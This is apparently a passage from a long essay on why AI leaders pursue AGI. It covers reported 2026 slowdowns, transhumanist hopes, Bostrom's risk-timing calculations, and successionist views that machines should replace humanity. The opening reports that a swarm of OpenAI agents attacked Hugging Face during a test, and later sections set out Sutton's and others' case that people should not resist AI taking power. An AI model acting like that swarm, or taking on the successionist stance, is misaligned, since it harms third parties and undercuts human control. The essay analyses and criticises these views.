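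Some of them soon slowed down briefly. During a test that same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

In his essay of September 12, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months, and that companies must therefore improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading laboratory, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed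 a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators observe, which Infobae pointed out is different from slowing down. Any actual slowdown depended on others. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way. Later in September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time at what it called "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

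On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. He asked Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay. A voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House gained some deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an outside auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal controls by 31 January. These deadlines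 concern monitoring and do not limit the pace of development.

Sceptics doubt both the size of the sacrifice and the reason for it. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since only the company knew the original date. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, with one new model ten days after the September essay and two more ten days before its shares began trading in November. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when it called for a slower race. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to keep the leader in front, so the call alone isn't enough to tell whether Amodei is worried or just wants to protect Anthropic's lead.

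The delays are better evidence, because companies gave something up to make them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, though smaller experiments continued. So companies can slow down alone, at least by a few weeks. Amodei thinks greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two, and no company has offered to wait that long by itself.

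### If the others agreed to stop

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. He left when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying. Hardly any of his colleagues did the same, and he later recalled that the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

The race argument is a reason to build AGI only as long as someone worse would otherwise build it first. Developers who had no other reason would stop, as Rotblat did, once their rivals had stopped and they could verify it. Until then, they would try to bring that about by stating the terms on which they would stop, opening their laboratories to inspectors and supporting laws that also bound them. They would not have to stop alone, so Anthropic's retreat in February and Amodei's insistence that the law cover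 everyone are both compatible with sincere belief in the argument.

OpenAI's charter pledges to give way to a careful rival, typically once that rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. In November 2026 it declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of the future. It now opposes "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Altman's 2015 email, by contrast, was about who would be first.

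Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. (He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that.) An agreement that China kept would address the first reason but not the other two. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody, and suspects he would not. If so, the race explains why Amodei won't pause alone, but his opposition to a universal pause would come from his hope for cures. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which might well make him want powerful AI soon even if nobody else were building it.

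## Longer lives and enhanced minds: the transhumanist case

Transhumanists expect medicine to learn to treat ageing itself one day, and they hope this happens before they die. They think that nearly everyone alive today may, like Amodei's father, die shortly before a cure arrives. Transhumanism is older than any AI company, and at first it had nothing to do with computers.

### From Huxley to Kurzweil

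Julian Huxley, a British biologist and the first head of UNESCO, popularised the word. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism* he called human life so far "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance" and argued that most people develop only a small fraction of their abilities. He thought the whole species could rise above this, and his methods were mild by later standards. He wanted better education, beautiful towns, techniques for spiritual experience and slower population growth. He didn't mention intelligent machines or living forever, and he described the goal as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". (He was also a committed eugenicist, which critics of transhumanism often bring up.)

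Max More, a philosopher who ran the Extropy Institute in California, defined transhumanism in 1990 as seeking to continue the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form" through science and technology, as he recalls in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. His group took its name from "extropy", its word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The group's 1992 principles, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, include "an unlimited lifespan". In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), More presented these ideas as an extension of humanism, writing that transhumanists share humanists' trust in reason and concern for human well-being but also challenge human limits.

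Nick Bostrom, the philosopher to whom Hinton admitted his curiosity in 2015, helped bring transhumanism into academia. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and, with 21 others, wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), a manifesto in which they look forward to overcoming ageing. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), he argued that superintelligence could radically transform the human condition, but that transhumanism does not depend on it.

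Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who joined Google in 2012, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. He also predicted that the "Singularity", when people would merge with machines and intelligence would grow beyond anything we can now imagine, would come in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

The 2029 forecast looks far better now than it did in 2005. Kurzweil's measure is the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has not yet won his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, because its terms call for conversations of about two hours.

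His forecasts about the body have been less accurate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described a 2019 in which life expectancy had passed 100. The actual figure in the United States that year was about 79. He now expects diligent people to reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to their remaining life for every year that passes. Life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country rose by about three months a year from 1840 to 2000, so gains would have to come roughly four times as fast.

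### Why the deadline brings in AGI

Transhumanists who want AGI start from the fact that they will die. They argue that ageing is physical damage, which medicine could in principle repair. Human researchers probably won't work out how in time for most people now alive, but AGI might.

The argument for longer lives differs from the argument about cures because people who want to live longer themselves need the treatment within their lifetime. A cancer drug that arrives in 2080 will still help the patients of 2080, but a treatment for ageing that arrives then will be too late for a 60-year-old today, so she has a reason to want AGI soon.

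Treatments for ageing also take the longest to test, because finding out whether one lets people live to 130 means waiting for them to reach that age. Researchers may find faster methods, such as blood tests that reliably measure biological age, and a treatment that added ten healthy years would give people more time to benefit from the next one. But nobody has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people.

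Altman has put his own money into this hope. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that wants to add ten years to healthy human life. In 2018 the same magazine reported that he had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains well enough for their contents to be copied into a computer later. These payments are better evidence of what he wants than an essay would be, but they don't show that he wants AGI for this reason, since Retro works on ageing without AGI. When OpenAI helped Retro in 2025, it used a small specialised model to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells.

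### Merging with the machines

Altman gave a different reason for enhancement in a blog post from 2017. Altman, in *The Merge*, started from the belief that people will build something smarter than themselves unless they destroy themselves first. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He concluded that a merge between people and AI is "probably our best-case scenario", because then everyone would be on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

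By merging he meant anything from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it had already begun, since phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. Hudson (2017) disagreed in *We're not in the merge*, objecting that the argument assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. Friendship with a chatbot wouldn't stop a conflict over who is dominant, because a person could be very attached to a system that wanted something else.

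In 2025 Altman still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reported. On 1 May 2026 he tweeted that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) treats this as a reassuring new line that conflicts with his 2017 post. The two statements are closer than The Nation suggests, because in 2017 he argued for merging as the alternative to being replaced. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* counters that a merge would itself end the human species. That depends on how much a person could change and still be human, which Altman didn't say.

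Elon Musk started Neuralink, which makes an implant that reads signals from the brain, in 2016 for much the same reason. Its stated mission is to restore independence to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". The early users have mostly been people with paralysis, who control a computer by thinking. But at the company's launch event in 2019, Musk said the long-term aim was "symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Even benign AI would leave people behind, he said, but a fast enough connection between brain and machine would let them keep up.

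Musk thinks the bottleneck is bandwidth, since people take in a lot through their eyes but can answer only as fast as they type or talk. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, argued in 2024 that the limit is the speed of thought. They estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube, so most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused. If they're right, an implant can help someone who has lost the use of her hands, but it won't do much to help anybody keep up with a superintelligence unless it also speeds up thinking, which Neuralink has not done for anyone.

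Musk and Altman both see enhancement as a way of coping with AI. That can explain why Musk founded Neuralink and why Altman later helped start Merge Labs, a brain-interface company, but not why either would build AGI, since without AGI there would be nothing to keep up with. Only the hope of longer and better lives counts as a transhumanist reason to build AGI.

### A hundred trillion lives a second

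Bostrom has twice considered, 23 years apart, how much risk that hope would justify, and his answers seem opposite at first.

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued from the interests of future people. He estimated that if humans settled the roughly 10 trillion stars in our supercluster, some 10²³ people could live there at once. If each lived a century, every second of delay in settlement would mean the loss of roughly 100 trillion potential lives. The figure would be vastly larger if minds could run on computers. This seems to be an argument for settling space as fast as possible.

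Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Stars last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the good future would last a billion years, waiting *d* years loses *d* billionths of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. That reduction is therefore worth a delay of up to 10 million years, and a century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just one in ten million. Bostrom wrote that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development, not its pace.

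The argument depends on the premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss, comparable to cutting a life short. Many people reject this premise and hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people with such a view should accept only a modified version of his conclusion, because those alive now would not survive a delay of 10 million years.

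### Forty years against fourteen hundred

In a later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom works out what the person-affecting view implies. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Some people say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, and he answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

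His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). A successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. The average remaining life is then 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

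(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The arithmetic is right, but the 97 per cent comes almost entirely from the figure of 1,400 years, which assumes that medicine abolishes ageing and that everyone gets the treatment. The table shows how the break-even risk changes with the assumptions. Bostrom gives the figures for 1,400 and 60 years, and the other figures apply his method to different cases.

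| Assumption | Value of never launching | Value of a successful launch | Break-even risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing abolished | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97% |
| Ageing abolished, but with only a 1 in 10 chance that you benefit | 40 | 176 | 77% |
| Lifespan doubles to 150, as Amodei forecasts | 40 | about 117 | 66% |
| Superintelligence adds 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Ageing abolished, later years discounted by 3% a year | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
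| The same, with aversion to risk | 8.6 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Ageing abolished, plus 10,000 years of other people's future lives per person alive | 10,040 | 11,400 | 12% |

Discounting means giving less weight to years further in the future. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years are worth only 32.6 of today's years, because the later centuries count for almost nothing, while 40 years are worth 18.2. This lowers the threshold to 44 per cent, which agrees with Bostrom's own results. At that discount rate and with no progress on safety, he finds it best to launch at once if the risk is 20 per cent and never to launch if it is 50 per cent. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise again, to 72 per cent.

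Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying instantly, so risk aversion matters. Bostrom models this aversion by assuming that the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Those preferences are still quite bold, since somebody with 40 years left would accept the coin toss if heads gave her a little over 100 years. Most people would probably refuse, so their real threshold is lower than the one in the table.

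Concern for future generations changes the threshold most. In the table's last row, a launch that kills everyone also destroys 10,000 years of future life for each person now alive, and the threshold falls to 12 per cent. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, and those lives counted in full, the threshold would fall to about 0.14 per cent. For people who think this way, the decision is nearly a straight comparison between the risk of extinction from AI and the risk of extinction without it. If superintelligence would remove a 10 per cent chance of extinction, they could accept a risk of about 10 per cent from AI.

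Nobody really has to choose between now and never, and most of the paper is about how long to wait. Waiting lets researchers make the launch safer, while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom's rule, before discounting, is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death now (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is 9.4 years, and the remaining risk is then about 19 per cent. Another year would cut it by two percentage points, but in that year about 2 per cent of people would lose their chance at a long life by dying of something else. If safety work halved the risk every year, the wait would be 3.9 years and the remaining risk about 3 per cent.

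So even in the patient version of the model, the best choice when safety work is slow carries nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. A more detailed version assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In that version, it is generally best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic's 14-day wait is a similar but much shorter pause.

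Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled by Bostrom's paper, partly because Bostrom did so much to make people take extinction seriously. He thinks readers will take away a case for rushing, while Bostrom has left himself able to deny making one by saying he only calculated what one moral view implies. Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. If an average person were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects she would think the question was crazy.

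*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and Bostrom is open about this. He put "existing people" in the subtitle, and he told critics under the forum version that he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one part of a more complicated view. Still, one critic made the good point that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, which humanity would probably not have survived.

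The model also shows how this motive could distort a leader's judgement. In its simplest version, someone with ten years left to live breaks even at a 99 per cent risk, and the sick and old should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. A founder who hopes to be saved from ageing therefore has a private reason to accept a risk that other people would refuse but would also have to bear.

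### Would a very long life be worth living?

All these calculations assume that the extra centuries are good to have. The British philosopher Bernard Williams doubted this in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He discussed a character from a play by Karel Čapek, a 342-year-old woman whom an elixir has kept at the age of 42. Everything bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought her boredom was inevitable. He argued that people's reason to go on living comes from what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to raise a child or finish a book. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to a person like her. If it changes completely, she has no reason now to look forward to the life of the person she will be in the year 3000.

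John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in 1994 that Williams overlooked pleasures that don't wear out. Climbing a mountain to prove you can do it is satisfying once, but people return to music, good food, friends and prayer all their lives, so long as they leave some time in between. People also change a great deal between 15 and 75 without regarding their later selves as strangers. If the change is gradual and they approve of each step, it's hard to see why a longer series of steps would be worse.

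Williams's argument is about living forever, which Bostrom's model doesn't promise. At a 0.07 per cent yearly risk, half of people would be dead within about 970 years. People could also stop prolonging their lives sooner, as the woman in the play does. Even if everyone tired of life at around her age, a typical person today would gain some 300 years, and the break-even risk would drop only from 97 to about 87 per cent.

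The more damaging idea for Bostrom is what he calls the "full cup", that a life of about 70 years is complete and more adds little. If it were true, waiting much longer for superintelligence would be best. He thinks people believe it because old age now means illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients clearly valued their time, but this is weak evidence of how anybody would feel at age 500.

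### Human nature and equality

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that human enhancement could undermine equal rights. He thought those rights rest on a shared human nature, a mix of reason, emotion and moral choice that he called "Factor X". He warned that if some people engineered themselves into something better, they might claim more rights than the rest. In 2004, when *Foreign Policy* asked him for the world's most dangerous idea, he named transhumanism.

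Bostrom answered in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that people already differ enormously in intelligence, strength and health, and that modern societies give them equal rights anyway. Because rights don't depend on equal abilities, he argued, enhancement needn't threaten them, and enhanced people could have dignity too. His argument works well for legal rights but less well for power, because a group that thought a thousand times faster than everyone else might not need to change the law to get its way.

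Fukuyama also worried that people who didn't die would not make way for new generations. Tyrants and chairmen would keep their positions for centuries, and their opinions would persist with them. By Bostrom's figures, if 8 billion people lived for 1,400 years on average and the population stayed the same size, only about 6 million children would be born each year, compared with roughly 130 million today. Transhumanists can reply that term limits are a much kinder remedy than death. Term limits work for presidents, but they don't address wealth, which people can keep for as long as they live.

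In *The Future of Human Nature* (published in German in 2001), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a child whose parents have chosen her genes can't see herself as the sole author of her life, because they have built their intentions into her body. He also argued that she can never stand as their equal. He made an exception for genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because anyone can assume that the child would have agreed.

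Defenders of enhancement, among them Nicholas Agar in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), say that parents already shape children through schools, diets and piano lessons. Habermas had anticipated this argument, and replied that a child can argue with her upbringing and later reject it, but can't argue with her genes. Still, nobody chooses their own genes, and it isn't obvious that getting them by chance leaves a person freer.

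This objection doesn't apply to an adult who chooses to have her own ageing treated. It applies directly to Altman's remark in *The Merge* that we will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". It may also apply to brain implants, even for adults who agree to them. If the company that made the device can change its software remotely, somebody else is again building intentions into the user, and she may be unable to argue with those intentions because she can't tell them from her own thoughts.

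## Machines as humanity's successors: the evolutionary case

Successionists would accept, or even welcome, AI taking humanity's place. Altman came close to this view when he wrote about a species designing its own descendants, but he proposed merging with them so that people would not lose to them. Most successionists think evolution has been developing intelligence for billions of years, and that humans are the latest beings to have it but probably not the last.

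Succession is the only motive for building AGI that doesn't depend on AGI benefiting people. A founder who wants AGI to cure diseases has failed if it kills people, but a successionist might still consider the project a success.

### Mind children

Many later successionists borrow from Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the fact that people inherit both genes and culture, and that culture changes much faster. So far it has needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can carry culture and improve it without help, he argued, it will no longer need people, and our DNA will be "out of a job". He thought this might have happened before. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first living things were clay crystals, which made use of molecules like DNA until those molecules took over. (Nobody has proved this.)

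Moravec foresaw a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he said this would not be oblivion. People would benefit from the machines' labour for a time. Then the machines, like grown children, would leave to seek their fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

Moravec expected machines to match people within forty years, or by about 2028, a forecast that looks much better now than it did in 1988. He based it partly on a comparison with animals. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) compares the flexibility of factory machinery without computers to that of single cells, likens the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates, and predicts that faster computers will bring robots comparable to reptiles and then mammals. AI hasn't developed in this order, since today's models prove theorems but no robot moves as nimbly as a squirrel.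 Moravec had already written in *Mind Children* that it is easier to get computers to do well on intelligence tests than to give them the skills of a one-year-old, an observation now called Moravec's paradox.

Marvin Minsky, who had helped John McCarthy write the 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field, took up the phrase "mind-children" in a *Scientific American* article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* Minsky (1994) answers the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He meant something milder than Moravec did. He expected people to replace worn-out organs, then extend their brains, and finally replace every part of them, until they had made themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

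Minsky thought people needed bigger brains because they learn so slowly. He cited experiments by Thomas Landauer suggesting that people store no more than about two bits a second in long-term memory. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that makes about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. A mind running on chips might think a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would feel like a year to it.

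If everyone gradually turned into a machine, nobody would have to die, and Minsky's future would fit with the transhumanists' hopes of enhancement. But he also discussed building new minds from scratch, and he called those our children too. Someone who replaces her brain piece by piece might survive the process, but parents don't survive in their children. Successionists have relied on the word "children" ever since, and it makes building new minds sound nearly as comforting as gradual replacement.

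### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who spent his career trying to build artificial brains, thought people would fight over the question. He first raised it in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), and worked it up in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005. An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence. De Garis predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them because artilects might treat people as pests. He added a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. (In the wider literature on AGI, cosmism is the view that AGI should benefit the cosmos as a whole and not only humanity.)

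In a later summary of the book, de Garis estimated that the human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, while a hand-held object that stored a bit on every atom could process 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many. In the 2001 draft, he used the same number to describe how Cosmists would value an artilect, as "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. But a phone does arithmetic faster than all the people in a large city combined, and nobody would save the phone before the people, so processing speed isn't a measure of worth.

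De Garis expected the Terrans to strike before it was too late and the Cosmists to be ready for them, in a war that would kill billions. He extrapolated that number from the death tolls of major wars, which rose from about a million in Napoleon's time to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War. That trend has not continued, as no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people.

He wrote that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with "a sense of religious awe" that drove him on despite the possible horrors. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he admitted, but in public he took the Terran side because he thought humanity should have the chance to stop people like him. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might call him the father of "gigadeath". He continued his research because he thought dangerous machines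 were decades away and useful ones would come first.

De Garis explained his sympathies by imagining a visitor with godlike powers who came to Earth three billion years ago, when all life was bacterial, and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything more complex. There would have been no plants, no people and no Beethoven's Ninth. If that would have been a tragedy, he argued, then so would be a decision never to build artilects, even though they might wipe out billions of people. In his view, we can't imagine the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth, just as a mouse can't understand general relativity.

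The story persuades people partly because humans came out ahead in it. It also leaves out that bacteria survived. Larger creatures ate many of them, but bacteria are still far more numerous than any animal, and trillions live in each human body. The precedent therefore supports adding new kinds of mind to the world much better than it supports replacing the old ones. Unlike bacteria, people also have plans, care about their grandchildren, and can object to being replaced.

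Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI, wants the new minds as much as de Garis does, but he wants people to be free to stay human. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), he recommended "Voluntary Joyous Growth" and AI that respects people's choices. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010), he names joy, growth and choice as the values that matter. People aren't uniquely important on this view, but forcibly abolishing them would violate the value of choice. Anyone who wishes to remain a "legacy human" may do so, as long as they don't reduce the joy, growth and choice of others.

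Goertzel would choose a joyful, growing world without humans over a static, fascist world run by them. He thinks such a choice is very unlikely to arise, because humans won't have the power to hold back the minds that come after them. He also suspects that any lasting guarantee of human well-being is "going be bloody hard to come by".

The opt-out is a weak point in Goertzel's cosmism because he gives no mechanism for enforcing it. As humans become weaker, the machines have less reason to fight them, but people can also do less if the machines stop honouring the opt-out. People who opted out would also need land, energy and breathable air in a world that others were rebuilding.

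### Richard Sutton's argument

The most prominent successionist among working AI researchers is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for developing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, a start-up that is trying to build AGI. He set out his case that year in a talk called "AI Succession" and gave it again, in a tighter form, to Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

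1. No government or other body speaks for the whole of humanity and can make everyone follow one plan.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.
5. Therefore power will inevitably pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced.
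6. This is one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, comparable to the arrival of stars, planets and life, because beings that merely reproduce will have given rise to beings that minds design.
7. Therefore people should be proud of it and should not resist.

The first five steps of Sutton's argument are about what will happen. In the sixth he calls the change great, and in the seventh he tells people how to feel and act. He was fairly open in the interview about this shift from prediction to judgment. He called the first four premises clear, allowed that the results could be good or bad, and then said he encouraged people to think positively. He said it was our choice whether to see the machines as offspring or as strangers.

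The argument is strong as a forecast, but vague. History offers some support for the first premise, although governments without a common ruler have still managed to limit nuclear and biological weapons. The fourth premise fits how humans relate to other animals but fits badly how they relate to each other, since physicists rarely rule countries, and people win power through money, votes, armies and charm as well as intelligence. Sutton can reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a person will be more like the gap between species. The conclusion gives no date, and because it includes enhanced people, it covers almost any future in which technology keeps improving. Patel accepted the four premises and pointed out that they allow many different futures.

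The argument for welcoming succession is much weaker. Death has so far been inevitable for everyone, and transhumanists don't conclude that people should be proud of it. If succession is certain, resisting it is useless but harmless, and there is little need to talk people out of resisting. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that the machines might "displace us from existence" and that people should still not resist.

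His better reason for not resisting is that resistance could make the transition worse. In other talks he has compared demands for central control over AI with demands for control over people, and argued that both come from fear. If a powerful new kind of mind is coming, the outcome may be better if people try to cooperate with it rather than restrain it. That is good advice about how to treat such minds once they exist, but it isn't a reason to build them sooner.

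### Larry Page and Elon Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person anyone has credibly called a successionist. He and Sergey Brin control more than half of the votes in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Almost everything the public knows about Page's views on succession comes from other people.

Musk gave his version under oath on 28 April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), he testified that Page predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and that when Musk worried about the risks, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who puts humans ahead of digital beings. Musk told the jury that this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists".

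Musk gave this testimony while seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and the story helps his claim that he founded OpenAI to protect humanity. Other accounts support the substance of what he said. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue at a party in Napa Valley, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark, however, is a friend of Musk's and an outspoken critic of the race to AGI. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Page had expected different kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best winning.

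Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, while the New York Times places it at one in July 2015. Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 proposing an AI project to rival Google's, so the idea behind OpenAI came before the insult if the Times is right and two years after it if Isaacson is right. The quarrel may have mattered to Musk on either date, but calling it "the reason OpenAI exists" is too simple.

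Page doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about the argument, either to confirm or deny it. His recorded remarks about AI are older and much milder. In 2007 he told a meeting of American scientists that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale, and that he didn't think it was as far off as people believed. He reasoned that the program for a human being takes up about 600 megabytes in compressed DNA, less than a modern operating system. These remarks show that he wanted to build AI and thought it was possible, but they contain no hint that he wanted it to replace people.

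### The will of the universe

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked on quantum computing at Google, bases his argument on thermodynamics, whereas Moravec based his on biology. Under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In its founding notes, from 2022, the movement urges readers to follow the "will of the universe" by favouring civilisations that capture and use ever more energy. It professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so in its view it matters little whether people or machines capture that energy.

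Verdon's argument starts from real physics. Suppose that some molecules can move along a path that releases an amount of heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*. Then that path is

*e*^(*Q*/*kT*)

times as likely as the same path in reverse, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If *Q* is 10*kT*, the ratio is about 22,000, which is why such changes rarely undo themselves. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England used this to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, might drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off, and that life could be one of them. Verdon extends the idea to companies and civilisations. Intelligence helps find new sources of energy, so physics favours intelligence, and people should go along with it.

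England's idea is a hypothesis about molecules, and physicists dispute how widely it applies. Even if it applied to civilisations, using it as a guide would justify odd choices, such as setting fire to forests because a burning forest gives off heat far faster than a living one, or burning all the world's coal as quickly as possible. People also cannot violate the second law of thermodynamics, so they need no encouragement to obey it.

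The physics makes more sense as practical advice. Civilisations that stop growing tend to lose out to those that don't, so people who want theirs to last should accelerate. This does give a reason to accelerate, but it depends on people wanting their own civilisation to last, which fits badly with having no allegiance to biological life.

Others press ahead with much less enthusiasm. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes "doomer" accelerationists, who on good days hope that building AI will teach them how to control it, and on bad days can't think of anything else to do. It traces their mood to a crisis in humanism, where the prospect of machines being better than people at everything leaves them no longer knowing what people are for.

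### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept only what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. His two main requirements are that it be conscious, with experiences richer than ours, and that it have autopoiesis. Biologists use that word for the way living things build and maintain themselves, but Faggella uses it to mean the capacity to keep growing and to discover new kinds of value.

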